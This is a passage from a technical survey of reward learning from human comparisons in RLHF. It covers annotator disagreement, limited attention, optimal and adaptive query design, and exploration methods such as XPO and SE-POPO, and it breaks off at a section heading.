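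Developers who know each annotator's type can recover the mean exactly under the Bradley-Terry model, but they may need many labels. Shirali and colleagues construct a loss that does this using only the queries on which all types agree. Suppose each query goes to one annotator from the minority in the +6 and −2 example and two from the majority. The log-odds of a unanimous vote for A rather than for B are 6 − 2 − 2 = 2, which is three times the mean difference. But all three annotators agree on only 1.6% of queries, so developers would collect about 190 labels for each usable query. Shirali and colleagues also prove that no loss for training a policy directly on comparisons can use the remaining queries and still recover the right policy.

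Fitting a separate reward model for each type uses all the labels but requires training and storing more models. Strong preferences still take many labels to measure. The minority in the example chooses B about once in 400 comparisons, so estimating its difference of +6 to within a standard error of 0.5 takes about 1,600 labels from that group. Features shared across many pairs would reduce this number.

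Models that share parameters between people have fewer parameters to learn. Liu and colleagues describe one that predicts a choice from the answer's features, information about the annotator and a matrix linking the two. With 4,096 features and ten facts about each annotator, an unrestricted matrix has 40,960 parameters. Restricting it to rank 2 leaves about 8,200, twice as many as a single shared reward has. Under the linear theory, the number of labels needed would also roughly double, if two patterns are enough to capture how people differ.

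*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) models clinicians' judgements about mental healthcare, with an offset and a slope for each annotator. The answer preferred by the question's author was always among this model's top three. Under the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, only the top five, which covered every option, always included it. Agreement with the question's author is not an ideal measure, according to the paper.

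When developers have no information about annotators, they can still look for signs of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a mean and a spread for each answer instead of a single score, and calculate the share of reward variation that the means explain. This share was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF and 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons, but 0.53 for the two combined. They also scored answers by a low percentile of the fitted distribution, which penalises answers that people disagree about. When they did this with a version that fits a full distribution over fixed reward levels, the harmful answer scored higher on 13% of jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to elicit harmful answers), compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

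Comparisons don't fully determine the mean and spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that doubling all the means and spreads leaves every choice probability unchanged. Doubling doesn't affect the explained share either, because it is a ratio. To set the scale, the paper adds labels that record whether a single answer clears each of two fixed standards. If an answer clears a standard of 0 in 84% of judgements and a standard of 1 in 50%, and rewards are normally distributed, its mean and standard deviation are both 1. The method needs this second kind of label, and people have to apply the standards consistently.

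### When people miss the difference

A pair can split annotators evenly because the answers are equally good or because the difference is hard to notice, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, represents both cases by writing the log-odds of a choice as

η + β·Δ.

Here Δ is the reward difference that the annotator would see after careful thought, β is how much attention they give it, and η is a default tendency, such as favouring the first or the longer answer. Both β and η can vary from pair to pair, unlike the earlier consistency parameter.

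When annotators' attention varies, there may be no scalar reward that fits their preferences. Let A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and suppose the log-odds that annotators prefer A to B are 0.4, A to C 0.4, and B to C 2. A scalar reward that fits the first and last of these would make the log-odds for A over C 0.4 + 2 = 2.4, not 0.4. Xing proves that a scalar reward can fit exactly only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons.

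If developers fit Bradley-Terry anyway, the ranking can be wrong. In this example, the better answer wins every pair. A beats both B and C with 60% of the votes, and B beats C with 88%. But with equal numbers of labels on the three pairs, the fit scores B at 1.11, A at 0.98 and C at zero. B ranks first because its easily noticed superiority to C counts for more than A's less obvious superiority to B. If developers instead put more than about 42% of the labels on the pair A and B, and divide the rest equally between the other two pairs, the fit ranks A first. The allocation of labels therefore determines which answer ranks first, even when the number of labels is unlimited.

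A richer model can't solve the problem, because the labels don't separate reward, attention and defaults. For any rewards, there are defaults that explain the observed choices perfectly. If there are no defaults and attention is never zero, the majority in each pair chooses the better answer, but we can't tell how much better it is. If the default is a fixed bonus for concise answers and attention is constant, Bradley-Terry fits perfectly even though the reward it learns includes the bonus.

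Limited attention also makes labels less informative. For a known β and η, one label's Fisher information about Δ is β²p(1 − p), so when β is small, even a label on an evenly split pair can provide almost no information. An adaptive method that seeks pairs near 50/50 may select the ones that people can't judge. Xing proves that when attention is low, determining the sign of a difference of size δ with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least about 3.2/(β²δ²) labels. For δ = 2, the minimum is about 81 labels if β = 0.1 and 8,100 if β = 0.01.

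A second bound covers adaptive querying. Suppose one of M reward functions is true, all are equally likely at first, and no label can separate any two of them by a KL divergence greater than d, whatever the earlier answers were. Then

P(wrong reward function) ≥ 1 − (n·d + log 2)/log M.

With M = 1,024 and d = 0.02, reducing the error probability to 10% takes at least 278 labels. An adaptive method may find pairs that people judge more attentively, for which d is larger, but it can't get more information from a pair than people notice. To get more from the same pair, developers would have to change how people judge it, for instance by giving annotators more time or help with checking facts.

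Xing looked for cycles in 15,001 decisive Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 language models. A scalar score left 4.2% of the squared log-odds unexplained, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise (p = 0.008). After a rough correction for noise, the loss in prediction was about 0.0013 bits per comparison, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.09 in log-odds, or 2 percentage points near an even split. Pooling different prompts and voters can also create cycles, so cycles aren't specific evidence of limited attention. A small loss doesn't rule out systematic defaults either, since a scalar score can fit those.

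Response times might help separate near-ties from differences that people miss. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The slope linking the true difference to the log-odds of a choice varied sixfold between people, which implies a 36-fold range in information per label near an even split. A label gave almost no information about the size of the difference, but average response time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. Judging angles is much simpler than judging long answers, where a slow response may just mean there was a lot to read.

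### Does a slightly wrong human model matter?

Every model of human choice is somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this for rewards inferred from demonstrations, in which people act instead of comparing answers. It constructs cases in which human behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but the inferred reward is very wrong. These cases are contrived, because the behaviour deviates from the model at exactly the actions that happen to be in the dataset.

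They also prove a reassuring bound on the error in the inferred reward parameters. If the log-probability of every action curves downward strongly enough as those parameters change, their expected squared error is at most proportional to the KL divergence between real and assumed behaviour, so halving the divergence halves the bound. Simulations and data from human players of a simple landing game supported this. The assumed model of human behaviour still has to be roughly right. In earlier simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality damaged reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

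The theorem doesn't carry over directly to comparisons, because a single comparison curves the likelihood in only one direction. The example with +6 and −2 doesn't contradict the theorem, because the human model has a large error there. At the mean difference of +0.67, Bradley-Terry predicts that 66% of people choose A, but only 41% do.

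## Which comparisons would an optimal design ask for?

An optimal design divides a budget of queries among the available pairs to minimise a chosen measure of error, and the best division depends on the measure. Developers should spread their queries over every way in which answers can differ if they want to learn the reward function accurately, but should ask mostly about near-ties if they want to put every pair in the right order.

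### Designs for an accurate reward function

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and a design gives a share πᵢ of the n queries to pair i, whose feature difference is xᵢ. If we ignore for now that some labels are more predictable than others, the information per query is proportional to the matrix

V = Σ πᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

and the covariance of the fitted weights is proportional to V⁻¹/n. A design can't minimise every entry of this matrix at once, so statisticians summarise it with a single number.

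- A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of V, which minimises the volume of the confidence region for the weights.
- An A-optimal design minimises the trace of V⁻¹, which is the sum of the variances of the individual weights.
- A G-optimal design minimises the largest value of xᵢᵀV⁻¹xᵢ over the pool. This is the variance of the predicted reward difference for the worst pair.

Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that D-optimal and G-optimal designs are the same, and that the largest value of xᵢᵀV⁻¹xᵢ under them is exactly d. For every design, the average of xᵢᵀV⁻¹xᵢ over the queries is d, so the largest value is at least d. The same quantity is the rate at which log det V rises when pair i gets a larger share of the queries. If any pair were above d, moving queries to it would raise the determinant, so no pair is above d when the determinant is at its maximum.

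In the linear theory of random comparisons, the typical error of √(d/n) was an average over the compared pairs, and the error on some pairs could be far larger. The theorem shows that an optimal design lowers the error on the worst pair in the pool to that average.

An example pool has 100 pairs of answers and two features. In 90 pairs, the answers differ only by two relevant facts. In the other 10, they differ only in whether they cite a source. If a share π of the queries goes to the fact pairs, V is diagonal with entries 4π and 1 − π. The variances in the table are in units of the noise of one label divided by n.

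| Design | Share on fact pairs | det V | Sum of weight variances | Variance for the worst pair | Average variance over the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the pool | 90% | 0.36 | 10.3 | 10 | 2 |
| D-optimal and G-optimal | 50% | 1.00 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| A-optimal | 33% | 0.89 | 2.25 | 3 | 2.85 |
| Lowest average over the pool | 75% | 0.75 | 4.3 | 4 | 1.6 |

Uniform sampling needs five times as many labels as the G-optimal design to reach the same accuracy on the worst-predicted pair. But if users meet the same mix of pairs as the pool contains, the G-optimal design is no better on average than uniform sampling, and even the design with the best average accuracy needs only 20% fewer labels. The A-optimal design depends on the units of the features. Counting facts in tens, for example, would change it but not the D-optimal or G-optimal design.

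### The best design depends on the unknown reward

For comparisons, the information in a label is p(1 − p)xxᵀ, so the matrix to optimise is

H = Σ πᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ,

and pᵢ depends on the reward that developers are trying to learn.

If the number of facts is the reward model's only feature, a pair that differs by k facts provides k²·p(1 − p) units of information, where p is the probability that people choose the better answer. This is greatest when the reward difference is about 2.4, which makes p about 92%. If each fact is worth 0.73, as in the earlier fit, the best pairs differ by three facts and provide 0.81 units per label. If each fact is worth 2, the best pairs differ by one fact and provide 0.105 units, while three-fact pairs provide only 0.022. A developer who chose three-fact pairs because they assumed 0.73 would then need almost five times as many labels as with one-fact pairs.

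One solution is to leave p(1 − p) out and optimise V. This is safe when rewards have a small range. If no reward difference exceeds 2, p(1 − p) lies between 0.105 and 0.25, so ignoring it can multiply the number of labels needed for a given worst-pair variance by at most 2.4. With differences of up to 6, the factor could be as high as 100.

A two-stage design instead uses part of the budget for a pilot, estimates the reward, and computes the best design for that estimate. The pilot can be rough. The twenty labels in the earlier example put the value of a fact at 0.73 with a standard error of 0.35, and at 0.73 the best pairs differ by three facts. If the true value were one standard error lower, the best pairs would differ by six facts, and three-fact pairs would still provide 55% as much information. If it were one standard error higher, the best pairs would differ by two facts, and three-fact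 pairs would provide 88% as much.

A sequential design repeats this calculation after every label or batch, so a poor early estimate affects only the first few queries. The same calculation can also determine which annotator to ask.

### Designs fixed before any labels arrive

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extends the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem from single pairs to lists of K answers that a person ranks. With K = 2, the rankings are ordinary comparisons. The paper's algorithm, Dope, represents each list by the feature differences between all its pairs of answers. It finds the shares that maximise log det V, draws lists at random according to those shares, collects the rankings and fits the reward once. With d features, the optimal design needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different lists, however large the pool is, so 5,050 lists are enough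 for 100 features.

They prove that, for lists of fixed length, the squared prediction error for the worst list is at most of order d²/n. They also give an example in which uniform sampling has a worse bound, dL/n, which grows with the size of the pool. In that example, all but one of the L lists contain the same information, and only the last reveals anything about a second feature, so on average only one in L uniform draws provides information about that feature.

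A second bound covers the number of misordered pairs. If Δ is the margin of a pair, its contribution is at most

exp(d − Δ²n/(C·K⁴·d)),

where C is a constant. This falls exponentially in n, but it says nothing until n exceeds C·K⁴d²/Δ², so pairs with half the margin need four times as many queries before it applies.

In one test, Mukherjee and colleagues took 2,000 questions from Nectar, a public dataset of ranked answers, and simulated people's rankings with a linear reward fitted to the data. Dope needed 150 rankings to match the ordering error that the next-best method reached with 500. The simulated people followed exactly the model that Dope assumes, so the test measures the design's value only when that model is correct. A more adaptive version that accounted for the unknown reward showed no benefit for K = 2. That fits the calculation above, because the paper's assumptions also limit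 reward differences to 2.

*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) presents ODPO, an algorithm that chooses comparisons with the aim of improving the answers finally selected. It starts from a large pool of prompts with several generated answers each and computes a nearly optimal design with the Frank-Wolfe method. This method first divides the labeling budget equally among the pairs, then repeatedly finds the pair with the largest xᵀV⁻¹x and moves some of the budget to it. In the two-feature pool, it would keep moving queries from fact pairs to source pairs until xᵀV⁻¹x was 2 for both. Annotators then label the chosen pairs, in parallel if convenient, and developers fit the reward once.

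ODPO's measure of error is the largest shortfall in true reward on any prompt when the system returns the answer with the highest fitted score. Let a* be the best answer's features, â those of the selected answer, θ* the true weights and θ̂ the fitted ones. Since â has the highest fitted score,

shortfall = θ*·(a* − â) ≤ (θ* − θ̂)·(a* − â).

The right-hand side is at most the error in the weights, measured relative to the information collected, times the uncertainty about the pair a* and â. The error is of order √d, ignoring logarithms, and the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem limits the uncertainty to about √(d/n). The shortfall is therefore at most of order d/√n on every prompt in the pool. In the passive bound of Zhu and colleagues, Λ√(d/n), the coverage coefficient Λ could be arbitrarily large, but the optimal design keeps the corresponding quantity below √d. Scheid and colleagues also prove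 a lower bound that matches their guarantee up to constants and logarithms.

They considered trying to identify the best answer to each prompt, but rejected this because the gap between two answers can be arbitrarily small. Finding the winner could then take any number of labels, even though the runner-up would be almost as good. They also point out that the best answers aren't necessarily the most useful ones to compare. If two excellent answers have nearly the same features, comparing them gives the reward model little information, and comparing one of them with a quite different, worse answer gives it more. Showing annotators bad answers does no harm, because only the answers selected afterwards reach users.

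### Choosing each pair from the answers so far

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) uses a sequential design. After each label, the algorithm refits the reward and recomputes H from the estimated choice probabilities. It then requests a label for the prompt and pair of answers with the largest xᵀH⁻¹x. The final policy selects answers using the average of the reward estimates from all rounds.

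Das and colleagues prove that the shortfall on the worst prompt falls as 1/√n. Their bound is proportional to √κ, where κ is roughly the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)), while an earlier bound for a similar method was proportional to κ. The number of labels required to guarantee a given shortfall therefore grows in proportion to κ instead of κ². If reward differences reach 4, κ is about 57, so the newer bound greatly reduces the number of labels required for the guarantee, though not necessarily the number needed in practice.

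They also construct a case in which uniform sampling of prompts fails. Each of N prompts has two answers. The feature difference between the answers is (1, 0) on all but one prompt, and (−½, √3/2) on the odd one. The true weights are α·(½, √3/2), so the first answer is better by α/2 on every prompt. A uniform sample of far fewer than N prompts will probably miss the odd one. If all the labels favour the first answer, the best fit among weights of length at most α is then (α, 0), which ranks the odd prompt's two answers in the wrong order.

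With N = 10,000, 100 queries and the value of α used in the proof, 18.4, this happens at least 98% of the time, and the shortfall on the odd prompt is 9.2. The adaptive rule would select that prompt within its first two queries, because no other prompt provides information about the second feature. But averaged over all prompts, the shortfall is only 0.0009, and a uniform sample several times larger than N would almost certainly include the odd prompt. The example is a good reason to choose prompts carefully if rare ones matter, for instance for safety.

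### Questions that people can answer

A Bayesian method keeps a probability distribution over reward functions and updates it after every label. Robotics researchers used to choose queries by volume removal, which means picking queries to rule out as much of this distribution as possible. If P is the predicted probability that a person picks the first option, averaged over the distribution, volume removal maximises 1 − P² − (1 − P)². This expression reaches its maximum of ½ when P = ½.

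*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows that two identical options always reach this maximum, although the answer reveals nothing. Even when the options differ, the difference may be too small to see. If a robot has only narrowed its user's preferred speed to between 0 and 10 metres per second, it would ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better. The answer would split that range in half, but few people could give one.

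They propose choosing the query with the highest expected information gain,

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward),

where H here means entropy, the uncertainty of an answer in bits. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the person's reward, and it is large when the person finds the choice hard. The table applies both rules to a learner with two equally likely reward functions.

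| Query | Chance of picking the first option under each reward | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical options | 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Barely different options | 52% and 48% | 0.50 | 0.001 bits |
| Clear choice, direction unknown | 95% and 5% | 0.50 | 0.71 bits |
| Clear choice, direction known | 95% and 99% | 0.06 | 0.01 bits |

Volume removal gives the first three queries the same value, while information gain scores the third much higher and takes no longer to compute. Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal worked in earlier studies only because optimisation algorithms tend to get stuck before they reach the useless maximum. They also derive a rule for stopping once even the best query would give too little information to justify the effort of asking it.

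In a user study, 15 people answered questions about simulated robots, and 12 people answered questions about a real one. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order. People rated the information-gain questions as easier, and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

Information gain is closely related to the D-optimal criterion. Once the distribution over rewards is narrow and roughly normal, the gain from a query is about ½·log(1 + p(1 − p)·xᵀH⁻¹x), up to the choice of units, where H now sums the information from all labels so far. The pair that most increases log det H also maximises this expression. The rule of Das and colleagues leaves out the factor p(1 − p) for the new pair, so if the size of a pair's reward difference is still unclear, the rule can choose that pair even when the answer is almost certain.

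All of these calculations depend on the assumed model of how people choose, which Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. If annotators are inattentive, as Xing describes, a pair may appear under that model to have a clear favorite that is not yet known, when people in fact answer almost at random.

### Avoiding near-duplicates in a batch

Developers usually send queries to annotators in batches, because refitting the reward model after every label is slow and keeps annotators waiting. But if they score each query separately and take the highest-scoring ones, they tend to get many versions of the same question. Finding the best batch as a whole takes too much computation. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) calculate in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* that choosing 10 queries out of 200 would mean evaluating about 2 × 10¹⁶ possible batches.

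They propose several shortcuts, all of which start from queries with high individual information gain. One sorts the queries into as many clusters as the batch has places and takes the most central query from each. Another, successive elimination, repeatedly finds the two most similar queries and discards the less informative one. The method that performed best in their simulations uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours varied sets. In its simplest form, it values a pair of queries with scores q₁ and q₂ and similarity s at

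q₁²q₂²(1 − s²).

Two queries with scores of 1 and a similarity of 0.95 have a combined value of 0.10. Replacing one of them with a query that scores 0.6 but has a similarity of 0.1 to the other raises the combined value to 0.36.

D-optimal design can handle duplicates without a separate measure of similarity. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build each batch by repeatedly adding the pair that most increases log det V, where V now sums xxᵀ over all the pairs queried so far. Suppose the best pair has xᵀV⁻¹x = 4, so adding it raises log det V by log 5, or 1.61. A duplicate would then add only 0.59, while an unrelated pair with a value of 2 would add 1.10 and would be chosen next. The selection needs no labels, because V depends only on which pairs are in the batch. It also treats a pair and its reverse as the same question,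 unlike a method based on distances between feature differences.

Under mild conditions, this procedure achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible increase in log det V for a batch of that size. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues start a new batch only when the determinant for the newly collected pairs has grown by a fixed factor. The number of batches therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, so annotators can do most of their labeling in parallel.

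### Designs for putting every pair in order

The designs so far reduce uncertainty about rewards even where the order of a pair is already clear. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) argues that this wastes labels. If a reward difference is estimated at 3 ± 2, the better answer is already known despite the wide interval. An estimate of 0.2 ± 0.5 is more precise but doesn't settle which answer is better. The paper also objects to measuring only how far the selected answer falls short of the best one, because a reward model that always finds the best of three answers may still rank the other two in the wrong order.

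Their aim is to order every pair in the pool correctly with high probability. With n labels, the standard error of the reward difference for a pair x is √(xᵀH⁻¹x/n), and its order is safe once this is well below its margin |x·θ*|. The best design therefore minimises the largest ratio of uncertainty to margin. The square of this ratio defines the difficulty of the problem:

ρ* = min over designs of the max over pairs of xᵀH⁻¹x/(x·θ*)².

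With ρ* labels divided this way, the standard error on the hardest pair equals its margin. Being confident about every pair takes several times as many labels.

Nobody knows the margins in advance, so Zhao and Jun estimate them in rounds. A warm-up stage uses a G-optimal design to get a first estimate of the reward. The first round then collects enough labels to estimate the reward difference of every pair to within 1, the next to within ½, then ¼, and so on. After each round, the algorithm settles the order of pairs whose estimated difference exceeds the current precision and designs the next round for the rest. Pairs with large differences are settled early, so later rounds are designed to order near-ties, though they can still query a settled pair if that helps to order an unsettled one.

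When every pair is settled, the algorithm collects new labels for all the queries from the main rounds and fits the final model to them. It needs new labels because the statistical guarantee holds only if the queries were chosen independently of the labels used in the fit.

Zhao and Jun prove that the number of labels is at most of order ρ*, times logarithmic factors, plus terms for the warm-up and for keeping the estimates of p(1 − p) reliable. They also prove a lower bound for every method that orders all pairs correctly with probability at least 1 − δ on any logistic problem with no exact ties. If no true reward difference exceeds B, the bound implies that such a method needs at least

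8σ(B)(1 − σ(B))·ρ*·log(1/(2.4δ))

labels on average, even if it is adaptive. For B = 1, the factor in front of ρ* is 1.6, so the two results agree closely on the role of ρ*. For B = 5 it is only 0.05, which leaves room for much better methods when rewards have a large range.

The extra terms make the algorithm with rounds impractical as it stands. With 100 features, 100 pairs, reward differences of at most 1 and a 5% chance of error, the formula for the warm-up requires more than 235 million labels. The theorem is useful for showing how the number of labels needed grows as margins shrink.

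For practical use, Zhao and Jun propose a greedy rule with no warm-up. At each step, it asks about the pair with the largest value of

confidence width − |estimated reward difference|.

For the estimates of 3 ± 2 and 0.2 ± 0.5, the values are −1 and 0.3, so the rule selects the second pair, whereas a G-optimal rule would select the first. In the reported experiments, the rule does better than existing methods. It has no general guarantee, partly because its confidence intervals assume that queries don't depend on earlier answers.

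### How much a single near-tie can cost

Zhao and Jun compare their greedy rule with a greedy version of G-optimal design on a simple problem. It has d pairs, each depending on its own feature, so a label on one pair provides no information about the others. All but one have a margin of 1, and the last has a small margin, ε. The number of labels needed to order a pair is proportional to one over its squared margin, so, ignoring constants and logarithms, a clear pair needs 1 label and the near-tie needs 1/ε².

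G-optimal design doesn't use the margins and divides its queries almost evenly among the pairs. By the time the near-tie has the 1/ε² labels it needs, every other pair has about as many, for a total of about d/ε². Zhao and Jun's rule stops querying a clear pair once its order is settled, so its total is about d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the totals are about 10,000 and 200.

Including the p(1 − p) factors gives more realistic numbers. Bringing the standard error down to the margin takes about 5 labels on each clear pair and 401 on the near-tie. The total, ρ*, is about 900, compared with about 40,000 if the labels are divided evenly. By the lower bound, any method needs at least 3,000 labels on average to be 95% sure of ordering all 100 pairs correctly.

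Suppose each pair consists of the two possible answers to one prompt, and the system returns the one that won more comparisons. The table shows how much users would gain if the comparisons were divided according to the margins instead of evenly, at two budgets.

| Budget | Labels per clear pair | Labels on the near-tie | Chance that every order is right | Expected misordered pairs | Average reward lost per prompt |
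|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 9 | 9 | below 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.065 |
| 900 | 5 | 405 | below 0.1% | 12.5 | 0.123 |
| 9,100 | 91 | 91 | 68% | 0.3 | 0.0003 |
| 9,100 | 51 | 4,051 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

With 900 labels, the division based on margins is worse on every measure that users might notice. It puts almost half the labels on a pair where a mistake reduces reward by 0.1, and leads to twice as many mistakes that reduce it by 1. With 9,100 labels, it is far more likely to get every order right, but the reward lost is negligible under either division.

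### When a near-tie is worth asking about

In that problem, a label on the near-tie gave no information about any other pair. But when pairs share features, a near-tie can be one of the most informative queries. Suppose one answer has three more relevant facts, the other cites a source, and people are evenly split. Enough labels on this pair would show how many facts a source is worth, which helps to order every other pair where facts compete with sources. Labels on a near-tie between two paraphrases add little information, as explained earlier.

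Labelling a near-tie may also be useful for its own sake if the order itself matters, for instance when developers use the reward model to rank systems. If they only use it to select answers, a mistake on the pair loses at most the margin. Requiring every pair to be ordered correctly then prioritises the wrong pairs, because the number of labels needed grows as one over the squared margin and is infinite for an exact tie. Some practical methods instead favour pairs with large estimated margins, whose labels are less noisy.

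A developer can adapt Zhao and Jun's greedy rule to this purpose. If the confidence interval is right, the confidence width minus the estimated difference is the most reward the developer could lose by trusting the current order of the pair. The developer can therefore stop when this value is below an acceptable loss for every pair, instead of waiting until it is below zero. For the near-tie with a margin of 0.1, accepting a loss of up to 0.2 means the width has to shrink only to about 0.3 instead of 0.1, which takes about a ninth of the labels.

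## Does adaptive querying change the exponent or only the constant factor?

When people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes and the reward has a fixed number of unknown weights, adaptive querying changes only the constant factor. It can change the exponent when people's answers contain no noise, or when developers don't know how the chance of choosing an answer varies with its features. The constant factor can still determine whether a project is feasible, because under some ways of collecting comparisons it grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

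### A known link function and a fixed number of weights

Suppose the reward has one unknown weight, and the feature it multiplies differs by Δφ between two answers, where Δφ is never more than 1 in size. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label provides p(1 − p)·(Δφ)² units of Fisher information, where p is the probability that the first answer is preferred. This is at most ¼, whatever the earlier labels were. Even a perfect adaptive method therefore collects at most n/4 units from n labels, and for large n its standard error is at least about 2/√n. With d weights and feature differences of length at most 1, the variances of the weight estimates add up to at least 4d²/n by the same argument.

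Random pairs already reach the exponent of ½ if they cover every relevant direction, so a better design can only lower the constant. In the pool of fact pairs and source pairs, the optimal design needed a fifth as many labels as random pairs to reach the same accuracy on the worst-predicted pair. In the example from Das and colleagues, where only one prompt in N is informative about the second feature, the saving grows in proportion to N. Larger projects tend to have larger pools, so a saving that grows with the pool could look like a better exponent in measurements, even though the exponent is the same for any fixed pool.

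### Answers that the starting policy rarely gives

Many developers collect comparisons in rounds. The latest policy writes both answers to each prompt, annotators label the pair, and developers retrain the policy on all the labels so far. The pairs therefore depend on earlier labels, but they aren't chosen for how informative they are.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that Online DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons as they arrive, can still fail after a very large number of comparisons. Their example has only two possible answers, and the starting policy almost never gives the better one. Training maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. With a probability that doesn't depend on β, Online DPO stays at least 1/8 short of the best achievable value until it has collected more than ½·e^(1/(8β))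 comparisons. That is about 134,000 comparisons for β = 0.01 and 36 billion for β = 0.005.

A small β causes the problem because it makes rare answers worth finding. If the starting policy gives an answer once in 268,000 attempts, the penalty for always giving that answer is only 0.01·log(268,000), or about 1/8. But a policy that never produces the answer gets no labels on it.

Their remedy, XPO, is optimistic: it favours answers that might be good given the labels so far. If such an answer is good, the policy improves, and if it isn't, the labels soon show this. XPO does this by adding one term to the training loss, which pushes probability away from the answers that the starting policy usually gives. Each comparison sets an answer from the current policy against one from the starting policy. If rewards have a range of R, the shortfall after n comparisons is at most of order

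e^(2R)·√(C/n),

apart from logarithms and factors that grow more slowly with R. C, the coverability, is small if a single well-chosen distribution of answers could cover everything that the candidate policies might produce. In the example with two answers it is at most 2. Guarantees for methods without deliberate exploration instead contain the coverage of the starting policy, which can be exponentially worse. XPO thus removes one exponential constant, but another, e^(2R), remains, and the exponent is still ½.

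### A large range of rewards

The remaining factor reflects how little people's choices reveal when one answer is far better than the other. Suppose the starting policy's answers have a reward of 0, and two new answers have rewards of 6 and 8. The new answers win 99.75% and 99.97% of comparisons against the starting policy's answers, and the difference between these win rates reaches twice its standard error after about 4,900 labels. When the two new answers are compared directly, the better one wins 88% of the time, and its lead over 50% reaches twice its standard error after about three labels. If both rewards were 3 higher, comparing through the starting policy would take about 20 times as many labels, while comparing directly would still take about three.

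Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the exponential factor in earlier guarantees to this effect. When a choice is almost certain, a small error in its probability can correspond to an error in reward about e^R times as large. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, avoids the problem by replacing the opponent as the policy improves:

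1. The first opponent is the starting policy. Annotators compare its answers with those of the policy in training, which developers update after each label.
2. Training adds a bonus for policies that might win often against this opponent. The optimism is about win rates, not rewards, because labels measure win rates directly.
3. After a fixed number of labels, the trained policy becomes the new opponent. This repeats about R times.

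If the opponent is much worse than the best policy, a policy that nearly matches the best win rate against it must be better than the opponent by at least a constant amount. Replacing the opponent with the improved policy about R times therefore brings it close to the best policy. Once the trained policy's answers have rewards at most 1 higher than the opponent's, the shortfall in reward is at most 20R times the shortfall in win probability, so the exponential factor disappears.

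Chen and colleagues prove that SE-POPO comes within ε of the best policy after about d·R⁷/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithms, so the error still falls as n^(−½). Their main theorem assumes that the choice probability itself is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and the two answers. Doubling R from 4 to 8 multiplies the number of comparisons in this bound by 128, but in XPO's bound by at least e^16, or about 9 million.

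How many comparisons adaptive querying saves depends on what developers want to learn. SE-POPO finds good answers without measuring how much worse the bad ones are. If every available pair has a reward difference of 10, nearly every label is predictable, so measuring these differences takes many comparisons no matter which pairs are chosen.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues is consistent with the idea, though the effect is small. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, using labels from a reward model. The final policy beat the starting model 91.2% of the time when both answers in each training pair came from the latest policy, and 89.4% of the time when one answer always came from the starting model. The two win rates were almost equal after the second round.

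### Optimism about the wrong pair

Optimistic methods can still choose uninformative comparisons. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) constructs a case with one good answer and two equally poor ones. The method it examines, VPO, draws both answers from its current policy. If VPO misses the good answer in the first round, its optimism favors the two poor answers, because they haven't been compared with the good one. It then compares the poor answers with each other, which doesn't show how either compares with the good one. With probability at least 16%, VPO stays at least ½ short of the best value for about ½·e^(R/β) rounds.

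Li and Yan also prove that always comparing against the starting policy can fail. Their proof uses three answers with rewards of 0, R − 2 and R, as in the example with 0, 6 and 8. Their own method compares an answer from the latest policy with one from the policy just before it, to estimate the difference in reward between the two policies.

For this method, the shortfall averaged over n rounds is at most of order n^(−1/(β+2)), times factors polynomial in R and the number of answers. The exponent is ½ when β = 0 and falls to ⅓ when β = 1. Li and Yan conjecture that no method can remove the exponential constants without a smaller exponent. The exponent barely changes at the values of β they report for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. At β = 0.02, it is 0.495, so halving the bound takes 4.06 times as many comparisons instead of 4.

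The result for SE-POPO doesn't refute the conjecture, because it requires β to shrink towards zero as the number of comparisons grows. Li and Yan's guarantee covers only a single prompt with a limited list of answers, so it doesn't yet apply to a language model that has to generalise across prompts.

### Noiseless answers and a single threshold

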